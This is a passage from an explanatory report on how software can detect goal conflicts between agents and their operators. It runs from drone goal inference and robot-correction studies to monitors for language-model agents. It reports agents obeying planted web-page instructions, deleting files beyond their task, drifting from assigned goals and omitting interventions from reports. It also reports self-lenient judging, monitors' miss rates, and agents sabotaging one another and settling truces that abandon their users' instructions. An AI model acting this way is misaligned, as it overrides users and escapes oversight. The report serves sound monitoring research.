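All the methods so far choose a goal from a fixed list, even when every goal on it is wrong. Suppose the drone moves towards base to keep its radio link open, but the list contains only searching and saving its battery. The calculation is the same as before, so after four steps the monitor gives a 94 per cent probability that the drone is saving its battery.

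The error is no smaller when the drone does something odd. If a sideways step has a probability of 0.02 under "save the battery" and 0.05 under "search", then after four such steps the monitor gives "search" a probability of more than 99 per cent. Yet a searching drone would take those four steps only about six times in a million. Bayes' rule compares the goals on the list only with each other, and because it scales their probabilities to add up to 1, the result does not show how badly they all fit the drone's actions.

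A simple precaution is to add "something else" to the list of possible goals, and to assume that a drone with this goal picks each of nine possible moves equally often. If "something else" starts with a probability of 1 per cent, four sideways steps raise it to 21 per cent and eight raise it to 87 per cent. The monitor still can't identify the goal, but it can report that the list is probably incomplete.

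Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) developed a more flexible version of this idea in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Their robot estimates β, the reliability of a person's choices, along with the person's objective. If one of the objectives it knows explains what the person does, the estimated β for that objective will be high. If the person's choices look almost random under every objective, the right one is probably missing. The robot can flag this when the most probable β falls below a threshold for all the objectives it knows.

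In one study, 12 people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's list of possible objectives covered efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When participants tried to protect the laptop, the robot inferred the right objective with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which wasn't on the list, its confidence was low for every listed objective.

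The robot did less well in two further cases. In the first, which used a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident that the objective was to avoid the laptop. In the second, participants had to keep the cup close to the table, an objective that was on the list. The best path by the robot's formula dropped the cup to table height at once, but most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked unreliable to the robot, which needed all 12 to identify the objective clearly.

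A low β can thus mean that the person's objective is missing from the list, or only that the demonstration was clumsy or unusual. A high β can occur when a wrong objective happens to fit. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that such a false fit becomes more likely as the list grows, because a rich enough list can explain almost any single action. Only more, and more varied, input from the person can then show that the right objective is missing.

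### What a correction reveals about the operator

To find a conflict, we need an estimate of the operator's objective as well as the agent's. The previous section used overrides only as a sign of trouble, but a robot can also learn about the operator's objective from the direction of an override.

Take a robot arm that carries a cup too high above a table. It plans its path by adding up costs, such as distance from the table, each multiplied by a weight. The operator pushes the arm down. The robot works out how its whole path would change if it bent in the direction of the push, then adjusts each weight:

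new weight = old weight − α × (feature on the bent path − feature on the planned path).

Here α sets the speed of learning. If the push reduces the total distance to the table from 10 to 7 and α is 0.1, the weight on that distance rises by 0.3. The robot replans with the new weights and stays lower.

This standard rule assumes that every push concerns something the robot already has a weight for. Suppose the operator twists the cup upright, but the robot has no weight for the cup's angle. The twist also moves the arm slightly up or down, and the robot interprets that movement as a preference about height. In one demonstration by Bobu and colleagues, the arm began to swing up and down as a result.

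Their remedy is to check how efficient the push was. Let u be the actual push and u\* the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features the robot knows about. They estimate β as

k / (2λ × (|u|² − |u\*|²)),

where k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push and λ is the weight on the person's effort. With k = 2 and λ = 1, a push of 5 units gives a β of about 1 if 4.9 units would have been enough, and about 0.04 if 1 unit would have been. In the latter case, most of the effort went into something the robot has no weight for. The robot estimates from this how likely it is that its known features explain the push, and scales down its learning accordingly.

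Another 12 people tested the method on four tasks. In two of them, the correction concerned a feature missing from the robot's list, and the robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the desired path than one that learned from every push. There was no significant difference in the other two, so estimating β did no measurable harm there. In the questionnaire, participants rated the two robots significantly differently on unwanted changes, but not on whether the robot had completed the task or understood what they wanted. This makes sense, since ignoring a correction keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it what the person wanted.

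The experimenters knew the right answer because they had told participants what to correct, but this also made the participants' wishes clearer than operators' wishes usually are. When a robot assisting a person cannot explain a correction, Bobu and colleagues suggest that it may be appropriate for the robot to ignore the correction and carry on. This seems to me the wrong default in a team where goals may conflict, because an operator who pushes hard may be objecting to something important that the robot does not understand. Their alternative for collaborative work is for the robot to stop and ask, which would reveal the conflict.

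### Estimating how the operator wants the work done

Operators also have priorities that can't be inferred from a single push, such as whether speed matters more than avoiding detection. In *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, a dissertation at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, Schneider (2020) argues that researchers have concentrated on *what* an operator intends to do and neglected *how* the operator wants it done. The difference becomes more important as software such as autopilots and route planners gains more freedom in carrying out a task.

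Schneider represents an operator's intent as a hierarchy of quality goals, whose order can change with the situation, and a list of constraints on how to do the work. In a study with simulated remotely piloted aircraft, the experimenters introduced disturbances meant to shift the operators' priorities, and the operators ranked the quality goals several times during each trial. Schneider used these rankings to train and test an algorithm that estimates an operator's current ranking from data about the situation and the operator's behaviour.

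He reports "heuristically acceptable accuracy" and concludes that such estimation is potentially feasible. This cautious claim rests on operators' stated priorities, which may differ from the priorities they acted on. The approach still has an advantage over a list of separate goals. Many team conflicts are between members who value the same things in a different order, like the search robot and its operator, and comparing their rankings can show exactly where they differ.

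### From two inferred goals to a measure of conflict

With estimates for both sides, a monitor can calculate how likely it is that their goals conflict. It needs a table that says which pairs of goals can't both succeed in the present circumstances. Then

P(conflict) = the sum of P(person's goal) × P(agent's goal) over all incompatible pairs.

Suppose the monitor assigns a probability of 0.9 to the operator wanting the drone to search and 0.1 to the operator wanting it to return to base. There is a conflict if the drone's goal differs from the operator's. Before the drone turns, the probability of conflict is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. As the drone takes its four steps towards base, the probability rises to 0.32, 0.56, 0.76 and 0.85. The final figure is lower than the 0.94 probability that the drone's goal is to return to base, because the monitor is still uncertain about what the operator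 wants.

The sum depends heavily on the table of incompatible pairs. If the battery holds enough charge for both the search and the flight home, the entry for that pair should be zero, but a monitor that only measured how different the two objectives are would raise a false alarm. The sum also ignores how much a conflict would matter. To include that, the monitor could replace each yes-or-no entry with the reward the operator would lose if the agent pursued its own goal. Brown and colleagues used this gap in reward to decide whether a robot had passed their test.

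The formula treats the two estimates as independent, but team members react to each other. An operator who pulls the stick hard to the left may want to go left or may just be resisting a robot that is turning right. Bobu and colleagues note that fully modeling this mutual influence would require game theory. They avoid this by assuming that the person knows what the robot will do and doesn't try to anticipate its response. That assumption is reasonable when a person is correcting a robot arm, but much less so when an operator and a robot keep taking the steering from each other, which is when a conflict measure would be most useful.

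Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, model two agents together and infer from one agent's actions whether it is trying to help or hinder the other, for example in getting up a hill or opening a box. Their method would suit an agent that sets out to obstruct its teammate. But the search robot blocks its operator as a side effect of going home, so looking only for an intention to hinder could miss the conflict.

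### What actions can't settle

Even perfect observation leaves the objective uncertain. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, mathematically describe all the reward functions for which a given behaviour is optimal. This set is always large, and it includes the all-zero and doubled rewards from Brown and colleagues' island example. An algorithm that returns a single objective therefore needs a further rule for choosing one from the set.

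A monitor watching a drone may not be able to tell which of several goals explains the drone's actions. Much of this ambiguity is harmless, because goals that lead to the same actions block the operator in the same way. It matters when circumstances change, such as when someone offers a search robot a fresh battery, because the goals may then lead to different actions.

Inferring a member's goal is harder if the member may also be irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that behaviour depends on both what an agent prefers and how it turns preferences into actions. A drone that flies home may want to save its battery and be good at doing so, or it may want to run its battery flat and always choose the worst action for that purpose. The formula for noisily rational choice allows both explanations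 because it depends only on β times the value, which stays the same when the signs of both are reversed.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer can't identify an agent's goal just by choosing the simplest explanation of its behaviour. Absurd explanations, such as a perfectly rational agent whose only preference is to do exactly what it did, can be about as simple as any other. A realistic account of a person, with particular preferences and weaknesses, is likely to be more complicated. They conclude that the observer needs assumptions that observation can't supply.

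Even so, observers can infer goals in practice if their assumptions are good. Requiring β to be zero or more already excludes the drone that always does the opposite of what it wants. Observers can also learn how a member acts when its goal is known, then use that knowledge to infer unknown goals. GRAIL does this with demonstrations labelled by goal, and Bobu and colleagues did it by telling people what to correct and recording how efficiently they pushed. This knowledge may not carry over to unknown goals, because a person under stress, or an agent outside its training, may be irrational in new ways.

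The argument is also a bigger problem for the operator's side of a conflict measure than for the drone's. To predict that a drone will abandon the search, a monitor only has to predict its actions, whatever mix of aims and errors produces them. But it also has to identify what the operator would count as a loss. If it treats a slip as a preference, it may report no conflict while the operator's real goal fails. The monitor can ask the operator, which is easier than inferring the goal and gives evidence that doesn't depend on how skilfully the operator acts.

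Two goals also can't be told apart while they make the same actions equally likely, whatever is assumed about the agent's rationality. If base and the next search area lie in the same direction, each step that way may have a probability of 0.7 under both goals, and the probability that the drone is saving its battery stays at 0.1 however many steps it takes. Similarly, when the wall in the maze experiment had no gap, participants couldn't tell whether the dot's goal was A or B until it had passed the wall. A habit like the detour through the park can distinguish two goals before efficiency does, and so can a task designed to reveal them early. Without either, an agent with the wrong goal looks like a good teammate until the two goals require different actions.

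## Can software tell when a language-model agent departs from its user's goal?

A language-model agent usually starts from an instruction in words, so software that supervises it can compare each action with that instruction instead of inferring the agent's goal from a list of candidates. The comparison is difficult because a sensible action can look irrelevant out of context, and a harmful one can look like ordinary tidying up.

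### What counts as an aligned action

Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, study agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They call an action aligned if it meets three conditions:

1. It serves the user's instruction, not some other instruction such as one an attacker has hidden in a web page.
2. It has no unauthorised or undesired result.
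3. It can reasonably be read as contributing, directly or indirectly, to the user's task.

An action that fails any of these conditions is off-task. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to extract the subtitles from a video and save them in the same folder. The agent does so, checks the new file, and then deletes the video because it assumes nobody needs it any more. Checking the file is aligned, but deleting the video is off-task even though the agent has done everything the user asked for.

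An inefficient, exploratory or unsuccessful action can still be aligned if it is a genuine attempt to advance the task. An agent looking for a file, for example, may have to open several wrong folders before it finds the right one. A detector that allowed only the shortest route would also keep interrupting agents that have the right goal but are bad at reaching it.

This leniency means an agent with another goal can pass if each of its steps could also help the user. An off-task action doesn't always create a goal conflict, since opening an unrelated program may waste a few seconds without preventing the user from reaching their goal.

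### Checking each action before it happens

Ning and colleagues' detector, DeAction, intercepts every action the agent proposes:

1. A language model makes a fast check. If the action is plainly a normal step, such as opening the mail program to send an email, it goes ahead.
2. Otherwise, the model looks for planted instructions on the screen, works out what the click or keystroke would do, predicts the result and compares it with the user's objective.
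3. If the action seems off-task, the agent receives the explanation and proposes another one, which the detector checks in turn. In the live tests, the agent could revise an action up to three times.

The detector also needs a record of what has happened so far. After each action, a language model writes a short summary of what changed on the screen. Using these summaries instead of the screenshots improved detection and cut the time per check from 18 to 11 seconds.

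To test the detector, Ning and colleagues assembled 558 recordings of agents at work. Three people independently labelled each of 2,264 actions, of which 1,000 were off-task. In the table, precision is the share of flagged actions that were off-task, and recall is the share of off-task actions that the detector flagged. The last column is calculated from precision, recall and the number of actions.

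| Language model in the detector | Precision | Recall | Aligned actions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 80.1% | 63.3% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.2% | 74.0% | 8% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 73.4% | 86.4% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 89.9% | 76.8% | 7% |

Two earlier methods had a precision of 47 to 61 per cent with the same models, so about half of their warnings were false alarms.

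The precision figures are high partly because 44 per cent of the labelled actions were off-task, a rate that would be unacceptable in a working agent. If only 2 per cent were off-task, the GPT-5.1 Thinking version would still detect 77 per cent of the off-task actions, but only about 19 per cent of its warnings would be correct.

### Does correction help the agent finish its task?

Ning and colleagues also ran the detector live, using GPT-5.1 Instant. For the attack tests, they picked the 50 high-risk tasks on which attacks had succeeded most often. Each cell shows the percentage without the detector, then with it.

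| Agent | Attack succeeded | User's task completed under attack | Ordinary task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 → 6 | 44 → 76 | 42.9 → 40.7 |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 42 → 4 | 82 → 84 | 26.0 → 30.7 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 32 → 2 | 48 → 60 | 39.0 → 39.6 |

Correction clearly helped under attack. Its effect on ordinary tasks is uncertain because Ning and colleagues took the figures for agents without the detector from a public leaderboard and did not repeat those runs. Differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

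The detector flagged 16 per cent of the steps in ordinary tasks, where there were no attacks. Nobody labelled these steps, but many of the warnings were probably false alarms, because this version wrongly flagged a quarter of the aligned actions in the recordings. The agents coped because a false alarm only made them propose something else, but an operator who had to read a warning every six steps might well start ignoring the warnings. The checks took about 7 of each step's 28 seconds.

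Ning and colleagues also report that agents corrected 78 per cent of flagged actions. This figure is weaker evidence than the success rates under attack, because the detector itself judged whether a revision was acceptable, whereas a separate program checked whether the task was complete.

### Injected instructions and the agent's own departures

An agent that obeys an instruction planted in a web page is working towards the attacker's goal, which makes the conflict with its user clear. Other departures arise in the agent itself, for example through faulty reasoning or a misunderstanding of how far the task extends. The detector found them harder to catch:

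| Type of off-task action | Recall |
|---|---|
| Following a planted instruction | 90% |
| Causing harm without any attack | 74% |
| Doing something irrelevant but harmless | 68% |

Weighting these figures by the number of actions of each type gives an overall recall of 81 per cent, which doesn't match the recall of any of the four models tested. The figures are therefore safer to read as a ranking than as exact rates. The ranking makes sense, because a planted instruction leaves text on the screen for the detector to find.

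Departures without an attack are also rare, which makes them hard to study. Ning and colleagues found 158 in the runs they had collected, and only about a sixth of those were harmful, so they created more. A language model chose a plausible unwanted action, such as deleting a file, and an agent carried it out separately. The researchers then inserted the action into a recording of ordinary work. The detector caught 72.5 per cent of the internal departures in these edited recordings but only 66.5 per cent in the unedited ones, so it may do somewhat worse in practice than its overall score suggests.

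It also often misidentified the type of departure, correctly classifying only 49 per cent of the harmful internal actions it caught. A warning is therefore more useful for deciding to stop the agent than for explaining what went wrong.

Agents do depart from their users' goals at work. Anthropic's incident log includes agents that deleted code branches after misreading an instruction and tried to alter a production database. The company calls such agents "overeager", meaning they took initiative in a way the user didn't intend.

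Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces permission requests with an automatic check, is supposed to catch such actions. gu-log (2026), a website, gives Anthropic's test results. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of 10,000 real tool calls by mistake and missed 6.6 per cent of the overeager actions. The full system reduced the false alarms to 0.4 per cent but missed 17 per cent of the overeager actions. The test included only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent.

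Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result from a stress test of 128 deliberately ambiguous situations, in which the check missed 81 per cent of the dangerous actions. Many risky changes were file edits that bypassed the classifier. The test identifies weaknesses in the check but does not measure how often it fails in ordinary use.

Software has one advantage over an operator who approves each step: it doesn't get tired. Anthropic reports that auto mode, unlike the company's human testers, blocked actions at the same rate however long the session lasted, though a constant block rate doesn't prove constant accuracy.

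### Goal drift

An agent can also lose its goal gradually over a long task. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) call this *goal drift* and define it as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its original instructions.

Researchers had four language models manage a fictional investment fund. In the system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives before it starts, they instructed the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They divided the stocks into two groups so that buying from either group served one goal but worked against the other. They then gave the agent news articles and emails that made a case for the goal it had not been assigned but contained no order to change goals.

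The drift score compares each run with a control run that had no such pressure:

drift = share of the budget spent on the right stocks in the control run − share spent on them under pressure.

If an agent spends 80 per cent on the right stocks in the control run and 60 per cent under pressure, its drift score is 0.2. If it spends a larger share on them under pressure than in the control run, its score is 0.

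When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores after 30 simulated quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. They fell significantly when the prompt also told the agent to ignore the competing goal.

That wording was not enough in a harder test, where the agent first pursued profit as a temporary means and then had to return to cutting emissions. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more the agent drifted. Agents were also worse at selling the wrong stocks than at buying the right ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks in all 240 runs, but in the hardest conditions it kept a few of the wrong ones. A detector that checks only proposed actions can't catch this kind of drift, because the agent fails to propose a sale.

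Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by altering the agent's context. Replacing the temporary phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated token caused little drift. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with meaningless sentences, drift increased with the number of examples. The agents were apparently imitating their own previous behaviour rather than forgetting a distant instruction. But most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

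### Newer models, inherited drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the fund experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under pressure alone, these models showed almost no drift over 30 steps.

Many of them did drift when they took over from an agent that had drifted. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 steps and then gave its whole history to another model. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the assigned goal, and in the hardest version of the goal-switching test, only GPT-5.1 did. A team that replaces a failing agent with a better one may therefore also have to replace the history that the failing agent leaves behind.

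Some of this drift may be confusion about the instructions. GPT-5 mini recovered fully only when the prompt explicitly stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held. An operator who sees such an agent keep the wrong stocks might suspect a competing goal, even though clearer instructions would solve the problem.

Menon and colleagues also tested the models in a simulated emergency room. The agents were instructed to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and patient deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. Most models followed the instruction, and most also returned to it after taking over from an agent that had drifted. Low drift here means obeying that instruction, which many people would not consider a good outcome. The participants in Lee's experiment who put the sickest patients first would have scored badly on this measure.

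An agent's existing preferences also affect which instructions it abandons. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 consecutive tasks and a rule that favoured one value over another. One rule required them to export user records without anonymising them, under an authorised agreement, while comments in the code argued for privacy. GPT-5 mini never broke this rule without the comments, but almost always did with them. When the rule favoured privacy and the comments argued against it, the model hardly ever broke the rule. When a rule favoured speed over security, GPT-5 mini was breaking it in every run by the ninth task. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, gave up privacy under pressure.

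### Why drift is hard to catch in time

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that drift is hard to detect because it builds up from actions that each look plausible. It adds that checking the finished work may reveal drift only after the agent has wasted a lot of effort. It proposes a separate steering agent, trained by reinforcement learning to detect and correct drift while the work is under way.

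Ning and colleagues' running summary may help too, because it can reveal a pattern across many steps. But they acknowledge that their detector evaluates one action at a time and has no explicit model of slow drift.

Detection also requires a standard to measure drift against, and few real tasks offer one as clear as these studies had. In the fund experiment, the researchers had sorted the stocks in advance. Saebo and colleagues could search the code for the setting that anonymises records, and they found this more reliable than asking a language model to spot deliberate violations.

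Sometimes the operator would want the agent to change course. Some comments in Saebo and colleagues' code were written as if they came from security reviewers or reported a demand by regulators. A careful programmer who found one would at least stop and ask before exporting the data. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that testers still have no standard criterion for telling drift from acceptable adaptation, such as changing priorities in response to new intelligence.

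Drift may also cover more than one fault. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes *commitment drift*, in which the intention disappears from the agent's later context, from *binding drift*, in which the agent keeps the intention but loses track of what the intention refers to. For example, an agent may forget that it has to keep a dataset private, or it may remember the rule but protect the wrong dataset. Asking the agent for its goal could reveal that it forgot the rule, but probably not that it is protecting the wrong dataset.

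### How far can an agent's own account be trusted?

The simplest way to find out what an agent is trying to do is to ask it. Arike and colleagues did this at the end of each run in the hardest version of their fund experiment, and the answers matched the agents' behaviour well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted least and never stated a wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini drifted most and stated one in a large majority of runs.

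Menon and colleagues found that several newer models identified the right goal but still failed to pursue it, buying the right new stocks while keeping the wrong old ones. An operator who relied on the models' answers would have missed the problem. Asking a model to state its goal can therefore give useful evidence of drift if it names the wrong one, but a correct answer is only weak evidence that it hasn't drifted.

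Agents can also leave things out of their reports. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, an Anthropic study (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), placed models in simulated jobs where they might object to their instructions. Most models that intervened without permission said so, but some interventions came to light only when somebody asked directly. The researchers had searched for situations that would produce failures and ran each model 20 times, so the results don't show how often this happens in real workplaces. They do suggest that an operator should ask specific questions, such as whether the agent changed anything that its report doesn't mention.

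Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, but Lynch and colleagues treat this reasoning cautiously because it may not accurately reflect why a model acted.

An agent may also be too lenient when it assesses an action it has just taken. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate the same actions in different contexts. The models tended to rate an action as safer and more correct when it appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation than when a user presented it in a new conversation. Simply telling a model that it had written a piece of code had little effect on its ratings.

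In one test, models wrote code patches and then rated them. When the models did the rating in a new conversation, they gave a randomly chosen correct patch a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one 99 per cent of the time. This fell to 92 per cent when a model rated its patch in the next turn and to 89 per cent when it did so in the same turn. In another test, this bias towards patches from the same conversation made models five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a planted instruction. Letting the models reason for longer didn't reliably help. An operator who wants an agent's work checked should therefore open a new conversation, even if the same model does the checking.

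### Could the detector share the agent's misreading?

A detector that runs in a new conversation can still make some of the same mistakes as the agent. If the agent takes "clear out the old reports" as permission to delete them when the user wanted them archived, a detector built on a similar language model may misread the instruction the same way and approve the deletion.

In one of Ning and colleagues' examples, a web page contained a planted instruction telling the agent to open ten terminal windows as part of downloading a dataset. The agent followed it, and the detector, which relied on the same page, also treated it as a normal part of the download.

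Several studies show that language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judge models from different developers shared errors about as much as judge models from the same developer. Across ten judges, the average correlation between errors was 0.21. If every pair were correlated that much, the ten would provide about as much evidence as three or four independent judges. Using a different type of model may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judge.

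The closest test of shared misreading concerns teammates rather than instructions. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, had language models infer how their teammates behaved in cooperative tasks, including the card game Hanabi. They compared how often one copy of a model misread a teammate with how often three copies all did:

| | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
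| One copy misreads the teammate | 32% | 11% |
| All three copies misread the teammate | 16% | 9% |
| Expected for all three if errors were independent | 3.4% | 0.15% |

The better model made far fewer mistakes, but about four-fifths of them were made by all three copies, compared with half of the weaker model's. Checking one copy against the other two would therefore have caught few of the better model's errors.

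Beaumaster and Schrater also show that the accuracy a system needs depends on how much harm its mistakes do. In their simplest case, if a wrong intervention does c times as much harm as a right one does good, intervening is worthwhile only when the system is right more than c / (1 + c) of the time. That threshold is half the time if c is 1, and 90 per cent if c is 9. A detector that only prompts an agent to reconsider can therefore be useful at a much lower accuracy than one that shuts down a drone in flight.

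Better agents may also produce failures that are harder to recognise. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three language models judge the work of 35 coding agents, then compared their verdicts with the results of software tests. The more capable the agent, the more often the judges accepted code that failed the tests. Li also randomly varied whether the judges saw the agent's closing message, which had no detectable effect on how often they accepted failed work. These messages apparently weren't what misled the judges.

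None of these experiments directly tests whether an agent and its detector misunderstand the user in the same way. Researchers could test this by giving both the same ambiguous request, asking each how it interprets the request, and comparing the answers with what the user says they wanted. If the misreadings often matched, adding more language-model detectors would provide little protection. Teams would then be better off with checks that don't depend on a language model's interpretation, such as a rule that blocks every deletion until the user confirms it.

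## What changes when several agents and several people share a team?

A detector that compares an agent's actions with its user's instruction is designed for one agent and one user. A team of two users and three agents has ten pairs of members, and any pair can have conflicting goals. An agent may follow its own user's instruction exactly and still prevent another user's instruction from being carried out. The agents may also resolve conflicts among themselves in a way that some of their users would not have accepted.

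### Counting conflicting pairs

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, define a group's misalignment as the probability that two members drawn at random hold incompatible goals. The members can be people, AI agents or a mixture. If any two different goals rule each other out, the score is

misalignment = (sum of 2 × a × b over all pairs of goals) / (n × (n − 1)),

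where a and b are the numbers of members who hold the two goals in a pair, and n is the size of the group.

Suppose two operators and three drones have time to search only one bank of a river. Three of the five members are pursuing the north bank and two the south bank. The score is (2 × 3 × 2) / (5 × 4) = 0.6, because six of the ten pairs conflict. Other splits give other scores:

| How five members divide between goals | Conflicting pairs | Score |
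|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| 4 and 1 | 4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| 3 and 2 | 6 of 10 | 0.6 |
| 2, 2 and 1 | 8 of 10 | 0.8 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 10 of 10 | 1 |

For a given number of goals, the score is highest when members are spread evenly across them. Suppose one goal has a members and another has b, which produces a × b conflicting pairs. If one member moves from the first group to the second, the number of pairs becomes (a − 1) × (b + 1), or a × b + (a − b − 1), which is an increase whenever the first group was larger by at least two. Conflicts with members who hold a third goal stay the same, because the two groups' combined size hasn't changed, so any such move raises the score.

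Kierans and colleagues give (k − 1)/k as the upper limit of the score when a group is split evenly among k goals, which would be 0.5 for two goals. But their formula for an even split of n members, n(k − 1) / (k(n − 1)), gives 0.67 for four members with two goals and 0.505 for a hundred. The score falls toward 0.5 as the group grows, so a small team can score above 0.5.

The full version allows partial conflict, scored from 0 to 1, and gives less weight to matters that members care little about. One example has a customer, a shop and the shop's recommendation software. For groceries, their conflict score is 0.09, since all three gain from a quick order. For household goods, it is 0.42, because the software promotes impulse purchases that the customer wants to avoid.

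The score ignores power, so a team in which one drone opposes its four colleagues scores 0.4 even if that drone controls the only radio link. It also treats all pairs alike. If both operators want the north bank and all three drones head south, the score is 0.6 and every operator conflicts with every drone. If one operator and two drones want the north bank, and the other operator and the third drone want the south, the score is again 0.6, but only three of the six operator–drone pairs conflict, and the problem starts with the operators, who disagree with each other. Averaging over many matters can also hide a serious conflict. When Kierans and colleagues simulated pedestrians and self-driving cars, the overall score stayed low even when their goals conflicted completely, because most of the eight traffic matters in the average carried little weight.

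The bigger difficulty is that an observer rarely knows any of the calculation's inputs: each member's goal, the degree of conflict between each pair of goals, and how much each member cares. In the shop example, Kierans and colleagues chose the numbers themselves, and they leave open how anyone would learn an agent's goals. In a small team, one mistake changes the score a lot. If an observer wrongly places one of the two south-bank members in the north-bank group, the score drops from 0.6 to 0.4.

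### Three agents and one codebase

When researchers assign agents their goals, they don't have to estimate them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model were told to rewrite the same server program, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. Each agent worked on its own virtual machine, the program ran on a fourth, and no agent knew at first that the others existed. Each model had 120 four-hour runs. The models included Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

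Each agent was only following its own instructions, but all the models soon mistook the other agents' work for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. They disabled each other's accounts, shut down each other's programs and disguised harmful code as another agent's. Anthropic says this happened consistently but doesn't report in what share of runs.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds: one agent locking the others out by force, all but one giving up, all agreeing to a truce, and the conflict remaining unsettled. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models were over within two hours.

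The 98 per cent figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because in some runs with the Mythos models, one agent locked the others out before restoring their access and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic concludes that a model that's better at carrying out tasks isn't necessarily better at coordinating, and may resort to force sooner.

In many of the runs that ended well, the agents apologised in notes attached to the code, removed their harmful programs, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a person to intervene. Anthropic doesn't report how often they asked for intervention or what they told their users. What they told users matters for detection, because a user who is told only that the migration failed has no reason to suspect that two other people had asked for something incompatible.

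The conflict was between agents, and the researchers built it into the instructions, so these figures don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. Anthropic says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the design, but it doesn't describe the case. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, adds that the agents could lock each other out only because the researchers had given them administrator rights. Anthropic also doesn't report a comparison in which the researchers told the agents about each other from the start. Some of the fighting may therefore have happened because the agents had no information about why their work kept disappearing, and a single sentence about the other agents in their instructions might have prevented it.

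### Agreements that leave users out

In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents settled their conflict with a contest over which language produced the fastest program. The Rust agent proposed objective criteria after reasoning that Rust would probably win, and reminded itself not to look as if it were choosing a measure that favoured it. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, politely gave up the codebase and abandoned their instructions.

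If each agent had a different user, at most one user could have got the language they wanted, so two would have been disappointed anyway. But the users might have chosen differently if anyone had asked them. One might have needed Go because the rest of the company used it, which a speed test would not measure.

Such a truce lowers the misalignment score without reducing the number of conflicts between users and agents. With the three users counted as members along with the three agents, the team has 15 pairs. Before the truce, each goal has two supporters, so 12 pairs conflict and the score is 0.8. Afterwards, Rust has four supporters and the other two languages have one each, so nine pairs conflict and the score is 0.6. But six of the nine user-agent pairs conflict both before and after the truce. Two users also end up with no agent on their side, although every user had one before. A monitor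 that checked only for conflict between agents would wrongly report that the problem was over.

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* recommends rules that agents cannot renegotiate. The system would stop and consult a person when instructions conflict or when agents keep overwriting each other's work. Somebody other than the agents would judge whether the task was complete. Repeated overwriting is easy to log and would probably have exposed this conflict early. It is a weaker signal of goal conflict in large projects, where agents also get in each other's way while pursuing a common goal.

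In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based game. In the largest groups, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but merged few of them, often because the changes were incompatible. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, mainly because the typical agent rarely edited files that another agent had written. Agents may therefore collide rarely because they are avoiding each other, or often just because they are badly organised.

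### Why checks on single agents aren't enough

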